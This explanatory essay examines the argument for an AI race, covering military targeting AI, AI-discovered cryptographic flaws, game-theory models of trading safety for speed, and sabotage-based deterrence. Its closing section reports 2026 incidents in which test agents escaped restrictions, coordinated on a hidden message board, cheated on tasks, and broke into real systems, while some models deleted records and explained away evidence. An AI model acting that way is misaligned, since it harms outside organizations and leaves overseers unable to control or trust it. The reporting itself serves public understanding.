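Maven combines information from many sources and helps officers find targets and plan strikes. The US military used it in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. If ten teams had split 1,000 targets and checked them all in that time, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. The checks may have taken longer, because planners can prepare and review targets before a war starts.

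One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

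The deaths are established, but AI's role in them is not. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a more capable model working from the same records could have made the same mistake. It might also have helped by warning that the records disagreed with recent images, but only if someone had given it those images and an officer had the time and authority to act on the warning. Reports that people ignored warnings suggest that a lack of information was not the only problem.

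Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving sees only the system's summary or must decide too quickly to question it. Arbel and Tokson expect an AI race to weaken this safeguard further, because commanders who fear a faster enemy will hand more decisions to AI. They point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A force that checks its targets less can strike more of them, but some of the extra strikes will hit the wrong people or waste weapons, so the number of targets struck is a poor measure of military advantage.

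### Hacking and code-breaking

In cyber operations, improving a model almost directly improves capability. Hackers need a flaw and a way to exploit it, and a model can supply both as text. They mostly don't need sensors, vehicles or new factories. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems by mistake during security tests.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, shows how little can separate commercial AI from military capability. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a new attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about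 $100,000 of computing.

The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Breaking a key with n bits of strength takes about 2^n steps, so halving the strength reduces this to about 2^(n/2). For a 128-bit key, that means 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, or about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using it yet, so the attack exposed no secrets.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the flaws while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

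The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The companies had not broken internet encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

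The companies answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both sides have a point. A pause protects little and delays defenders if China is close to finding the same flaws independently. But if China is further behind and good at stealing, every new result at an American company could become a Chinese weapon.

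Defenders also need time to adopt fixes. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but every bank, phone maker and government office must replace its own vulnerable software. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule. Less technical organizations will probably take longer. A faster model can therefore leave its own country more exposed for a time, especially if a rival steals its results.

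### Where the first two premises hold

Both premises are strongest for hacking and code-breaking. A lead of a few months in frontier models could give a state access to secrets that its rival cannot yet protect. But that lead may not be decisive. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so even an excellent hacker could not easily disable them. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even from a rival with superintelligence.

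AI can still give a real advantage in targeting, logistics and command, but having the newest commercial model is only a small part of that advantage. The military must supply the data, connections, testing and trained people itself. A country with slightly older models could field the stronger force if it did this work better. The US government could speed up much of this work without loosening any rule on AI developers, for instance by paying for more security reviewers or replacing equipment that cannot share data.

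This balance would change if AI agents could do most of the adoption work. A lead in models would then matter more in slower areas too, and the second premise would become much stronger. Neither government can easily tell how close the other is to that point, because AI systems are harder to count than missiles and tests of their abilities are imprecise. A government that overestimates its rival's military AI may therefore speed up in response to an advantage the rival does not have.

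## How competition affects spending on safety

A government or company that fears a rival can speed up by buying more compute, but also by taking compute and staff from safety work or cutting its testing short. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. They use most of these models to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. Competitors who all dislike risk can still end up in a dangerous race, because everyone can be worse off in an equilibrium than they would be if they all changed their choices together.

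### Trading safety for speed

Most later work cites the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. With probability s its AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster for everyone.

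Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent's view of losing to China implies an e close to 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by an amount Δ (delta). The leader chooses safety s. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so on average it gets:

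**s(1 − e)**

The second team could instead overtake by being less safe. To make up for its lower capability, it must set its safety just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with roughly that probability, and success is worth 1, so overtaking gives it:

**s − Δ**

The second team is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

**s = Δ / e**

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Any more safety would let the second team overtake it, and any less would add risk for no benefit.

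With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. A larger lead also makes the leader safer, which fits Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a lead. But at e = 1, the lead would have to grow from 0.2 to 1 to bring the risk to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied the effects of more teams and more information. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 1 and e = 1, if no team knows any capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows every capability, the chance rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

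Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety will put it in front. For a team that knows no one's capability, including its own, the same cut only slightly improves its chance of winning. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, but not when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

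### A leader that races and then pauses

Those teams choose their safety once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The probability of disaster in a given period, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the company moves further above the threshold.

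A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Each company's profits grow at α − β if both race, but at only g(α − β) if both stay exactly at the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each company's profit growth, which the companies must weigh against the hazard.

When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays despite the danger, and pacing cannot last. When it is above (1 − g)α, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. (Because the hazard can change during a race, the authors use a constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

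In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched companies are each worth 16% more if they both pace than if they both race. But if a company with a small lead slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then races again, it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither wants to start unless it expects the other to join.

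A leader that is already above the threshold may do best by racing a little further and then pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. Racing first lets it profit from its lead for longer. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because the wait would be too long and its existing models would stay dangerous throughout. Companies that put off pacing may therefore no longer want to do it later.

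Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Companies that also cared about the harm to others would be more willing to pace themselves.

### Three companies that share the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three frontier developers to estimate how much faster companies go than they would under a rule that bound them all. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

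Delay gives safety research more time, so one more month of delay usually removes some hazard. Each company accepts the delay only if it removes enough. For a racing company, the least it will accept is:

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

N is the number of companies. The monthly discount rate, r, measures how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. κ (kappa) measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, the smallest acceptable reduction is r, because one of the companies gets the prize whatever their speed, and they don't win any more of it by all going faster.

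Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A racing company then requires each month of delay to remove about 8.3% of the hazard, 33 times as much as the common rule requires. Of this, 0.75% comes from the term Nr, which is larger than r because each company ignores the damage its speed does to the others' prospects. The other 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

The three racing companies use half their compute for capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies as a group, they use 0.06% of their compute for this research, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe. That rule comes close to stopping research, so a milder one may be a more useful comparison. If the rule can lengthen the takeoff by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe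 is 47%.

The companies in this model race only against each other, with no foreign rival, so military rivalry is not needed to explain why they go too fast.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model is not evidence that companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8%, but the contest for the prize explains less of the difference. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of the risk of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff in particular.

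The benefit of delay also depends on how much companies learn from safety research. In Gan's main case, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If companies learned nothing from it, delay would only expose them to danger for longer, and even the common rule would not slow them down.

### Can a worse disaster fail to deter?

Common sense suggests that competitors will become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. Two states are racing to deploy AGI. Its value is V, and it is safe with probability p. A disaster would cost each state D, whichever of them caused it. The state that deploys first (the leader) pays a cost I, and the other (the follower) gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

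**Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I**

**Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D**

The disaster term, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)p). But leading brings an expected gain only when V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p). When V is between these two values, states deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

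As an invented example, let p be 80%, S be 0, I be 10 and D be 100. A state wants to lead if V is above 12.5, but expects a gain only if V is above 37.5. At V = 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each state would rather lead. Doubling D to 200 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but raises the second to 62.5. A worse disaster thus widens the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss.

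The pressure grows if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If each believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, stopping the rival from going first is worth 10% of 100, or 10. That fully offsets what the state loses by deploying, so it would go first for any prize above zero. Both states can accept this safety argument for racing at the same time.

Tan's comparison leaves out the option in which neither state deploys, arguing that the race is already underway and each side therefore assumes the other will deploy. In the example, mutual restraint would be worth 0, which is better than losing 10 or 20. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modeled the decision before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of moving first.

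In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, greater danger encourages restraint, because a leader that slows down makes the world safer. Fear of disaster therefore slows a race only if competitors think their own restraint would reduce the risk. A state certain that its rival will go ahead anyway lacks this reason to stop. That certainty is the fourth premise of the race argument, and Tan's result shows how dangerous it is when both sides share it.

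### People and AI models in a race game

Evidence on how people actually behave in such races is scarce. For Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round:

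| Choices in a round | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 each |
| Both Unsafe | 2 each |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for Safe, 2.4 for Unsafe |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of losing everything.

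The researchers analyzed the choices 338 people made from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

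The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In another regression, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being behind was no longer associated with taking more risk. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that unsafe behavior spreads between rivals than that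 falling behind causes it.

The game also leaves out the shared danger central to the mathematical models. A setback hurt only the winner, so players risked only their own money.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The AI models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

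Play differed even where the averages were similar. The researchers classified the games using eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing Safe. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fit none of the eleven.

It is also unclear how well AI models understand such a game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the game only 22% of the time. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%. Such results are a poor guide to how companies or governments would behave, but they suggest that a government using AI to simulate a race could get very different answers from different models.

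### Where the models can mislead

Most of these models assume evenly matched competitors, and two of the models allow only two competitors. The real race has several American and Chinese developers with very different amounts of compute. Tan expects the disaster term to cancel out with any number of players. But in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

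Gan and Tan also assume a single large prize for winning. If customers can easily switch to a later product, or a rival can catch up within months, coming first is worth less. In Gan's model, halving how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Arbel and Tokson's doubts about lasting leads are therefore reasons to expect less pressure to neglect safety. But competitors respond to how large they believe the prize is, so politicians who describe AI as a race with one winner could increase the danger even if they are wrong.

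The assumption that safety work always slows development is easier to dispute. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader of Armstrong and colleagues replied that developers have some incentive to be safe because their AI must work in the real world. A company may lose customers if its AI deletes their files or ignores their instructions, so preventing such failures can also raise sales.

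Suppose the 2013 model also assumed that better performance makes up for half the speed a team loses to safety work. A team's score would then be c − s/2, and the second team would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake. The leader's safety would become 2Δ/e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%.

Competition for customers gives companies more reason to prevent failures that customers notice than rare disasters that harm mostly other people. Customers cannot easily tell whether an AI that works well today would resist human control in an extreme situation. A company could make its AI more pleasant and reliable in daily use while neglecting that danger. Companies therefore have a commercial incentive to do some safety work, but probably too little incentive to do the kind that prevents catastrophes.

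Nobody has measured enmity, the speed of safety progress or the value of winning well enough to put real numbers into these models. Their predictions about the direction of an effect deserve more trust than their percentages, but even those predictions sometimes conflict.

### Which policies could change the incentives?

One way to make a race safer is to make losing less bad. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging rival teams into joint projects. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to share the gains from AGI. In the invented example above, promising the loser 40% of the value would be enough to stop premature deployment. With an equal split, neither state would gain by going first. But such a promise would be hard to enforce against a state whose AGI had made it far stronger than everyone else.

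A rule that binds every company reduces the risk of catastrophe much more than restraint by one company. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it.

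Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about voluntary restraint because the companies in their model can watch each other and respond. Each company advances only as fast as safety does, as long as the other does the same, and both race forever if either one breaks away. The threat of a permanent race can sustain this restraint if the danger is large and companies notice cheating quickly. If safety advances at half of full speed and cheating stays hidden for six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Beyond a certain delay, restraint breaks down unless the hazard is very high. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to AI companies, who could reveal progress before a model's release.

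In the 2013 model, information makes a race more dangerous because knowing a rival's position only helps a team decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it also lets a company punish cheating, which gives both companies a reason not to cheat. Transparency is thus more likely to help when competitors can use it to punish cheating. Tan warns that it could still fail near the end of a race, when a state that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

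Companies could go further and publish every capability advance immediately. In Gan's model this slows them to the pace of the common rule, because no company can get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and a foreign military could use whatever they published.

Governments could also require more safety work without limiting speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. However, the companies respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves less compute for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research helps because it makes racing less attractive relative to pacing. But racing can still be an equilibrium even when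 safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

Under Tan's proposal, the company or state that deploys first would have posted a deposit in advance, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only that competitor would bear the penalty, so it would not cancel out the way the harm from a shared disaster does. To make up fully for the danger, the deposit would have to be twice the harm that a disaster does to each side, which nobody could afford for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments, especially by companies, but a state that expected AGI to give it power over all its rivals might accept losing the money.

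## Dangers that a lead does not remove

A state that expects AI to give it power over its rivals also has to fear that a rival will gain that power first. This fear supports the fifth premise of the race argument, that falling behind would be worse than the added risk of accidents from moving fast. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in an AI race: being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. A lead protects a country only from being overtaken, and it can make war more likely.

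### Being overtaken

At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing yet. They do not see the same level of secrecy and technology controls as in the nuclear arms race, and China does not openly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has been inconsistent too, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behavior is weak evidence about secret plans, but it somewhat supports Mateusz's warning that a crash program could start the race.

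A racing country may also help its rival catch up with little effort, because spies can steal its work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and predicts that an AI project would suffer similar theft. Extreme security might put off talented researchers, and moving all the work to one guarded site would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

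How much a country would lose by coming second in a race to AGI depends largely on nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI is unlikely to let any country conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. To remove this protection, an attacker would have to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop almost every warhead fired in reply.

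Fearon thinks a disarming strike and an effective missile defense would both be extremely hard to achieve, even with AGI. A disarming strike involves thousands of steps that must all work the first time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can also add decoys. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's command systems, but only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory.

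On this view, an America with the second-best AI might be poorer and less influential, but it could still defend its vital interests. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can judge in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that people guessing about this may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon's answer to this kind of argument is that if AGI could do anything physics allows, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it, so racing for it would make little sense.

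### Why a rival might attack first

Supporters of racing often assume that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument. They also accept that governments know this and care most about their own survival, since otherwise none would feel forced to race. They then ask what a rival would do.

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence that could disarm China. Once the system exists, China could neither defend itself nor retaliate, so it would have to act earlier. It could attack American data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional bombs, and hope that the United States would not start a nuclear war over a limited strike. China might prefer even this terrible gamble to permanent defeat. The more decisive the advantage the United States expects, the stronger China's reason to attack.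 Katzke and Futerman call this the Manhattan Trap, after the proposals for a new Manhattan Project.

Tan shows mathematically how this differs from an ordinary nuclear standoff. Let q be the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons, I the cost of striking and D the damage from retaliation. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than:

**(I + (1 − q)D) / q**

If I is 10, D is 100 and q is 50%, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120. Doubling D raises that threshold to 220, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. Fear of retaliation does not restrain the winner of Tan's AGI race, because the loser cannot retaliate. Any threat meant to stop the leader must therefore work before the AGI exists.

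Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the trap. The rival might not realize what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but the race would then have to be very close, leaving no time for the safety pause that Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead to allow.

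A promise of good behavior would not easily solve the problem. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's work on why rational states fight. One reason they fight is that a state cannot always commit itself to a bargain. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to leave China alone and share the benefits has this weakness, because nobody could make the United States keep its word after it had won.

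There are also good reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in power. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

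The evidence from simulations is thin. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This shows that people see reasons to fight the leader in a game, but their mistakes there don't kill anyone, as they could in a real conflict.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt led the commission that warned against slow military adoption, and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals have reason to do so whether or not the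 state can control what it builds, because a controlled superintelligence could subdue them and an uncontrolled one could kill them.

The threats form a ladder, and a state would climb only as far as it needed to:

1. Spies find out which of the rival's AI projects are dangerous.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a project, so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. The state openly uses cyberattacks against data centers or the power plants that supply them.
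4. It attacks those sites with bombs or missiles.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also believe this standoff already exists, because AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Burying a giant data center could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site before it opened. They expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

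To maintain the stalemate, each side would have to make clear which actions would bring which response. One proposal is for states to build large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary chatbots.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a hard-nosed national security proposal, but it rejects the race argument. It calls a strategy of no restrictions on AI developers neither credible nor coherent. It also rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China could see the site by satellite and would respond before the project succeeded.

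Detection is a serious weakness in the plan. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether its computers are running customer services or AI systems that design their own successors. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

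Even with perfect information, a government would not know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are. It also raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists become legal targets in wartime if their models support the fighting. This question could soon matter in practice, because the Pentagon now buys from most of the leading American developers.

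The RAND essay also argues that the threat is not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and few governments would start a nuclear war over a training run. Cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether they would work. So the lower steps of the ladder may be too weak to stop a determined state, and the upper ones too dangerous for anyone to take. Fear of sabotage might slow a race somewhat, but relying on it would be reckless.

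An AI race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster weapons will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that a state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union partly automated such decisions with a system known as "dead hand". AI might also prevent some wars by helping governments monitor agreements and avoid miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues think the overall effect is very hard to predict.

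### Losing control: the incidents of 2026

Until recently, most evidence about loss of control came from theory and artificial tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and worked together through an improvised message board.

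METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway to help the group, while a few refused.

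The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the tasks were impossible. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly assumed that it would check how they had got those answers. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

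The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took limited private data and login details. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, but OpenAI did not notice until July 19, when an alert led its security team to investigate. By then the agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

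OpenAI blames the attack on missing safeguards and on several of the agents' habits, including cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks and adopting other agents' goals. When it later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software of its public product, the rate at which agents attacked infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

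METR's inquiry was independent but narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not study how the agents had learned to behave this way or how well OpenAI responded.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

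| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
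| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems they mistook for simulated ones, but it later changed its mind. In the Mythos 5 case, researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no single root cause in their training, and no sign that the models had coordinated or tried to hide what they did.

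These incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control. The agents pursued narrow goals, and OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. But a developer has to notice an attack before it can stop it, and OpenAI took over a week to notice.

### Did haste cause the incidents?

None of the investigators tested whether competition was to blame, though in theoretical models it leads developers to neglect safety. OpenAI's timeline offers some support for this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The company repaired it and restarted the tests within days, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A less hurried company might have investigated and extended its monitoring to these tests before restarting them.

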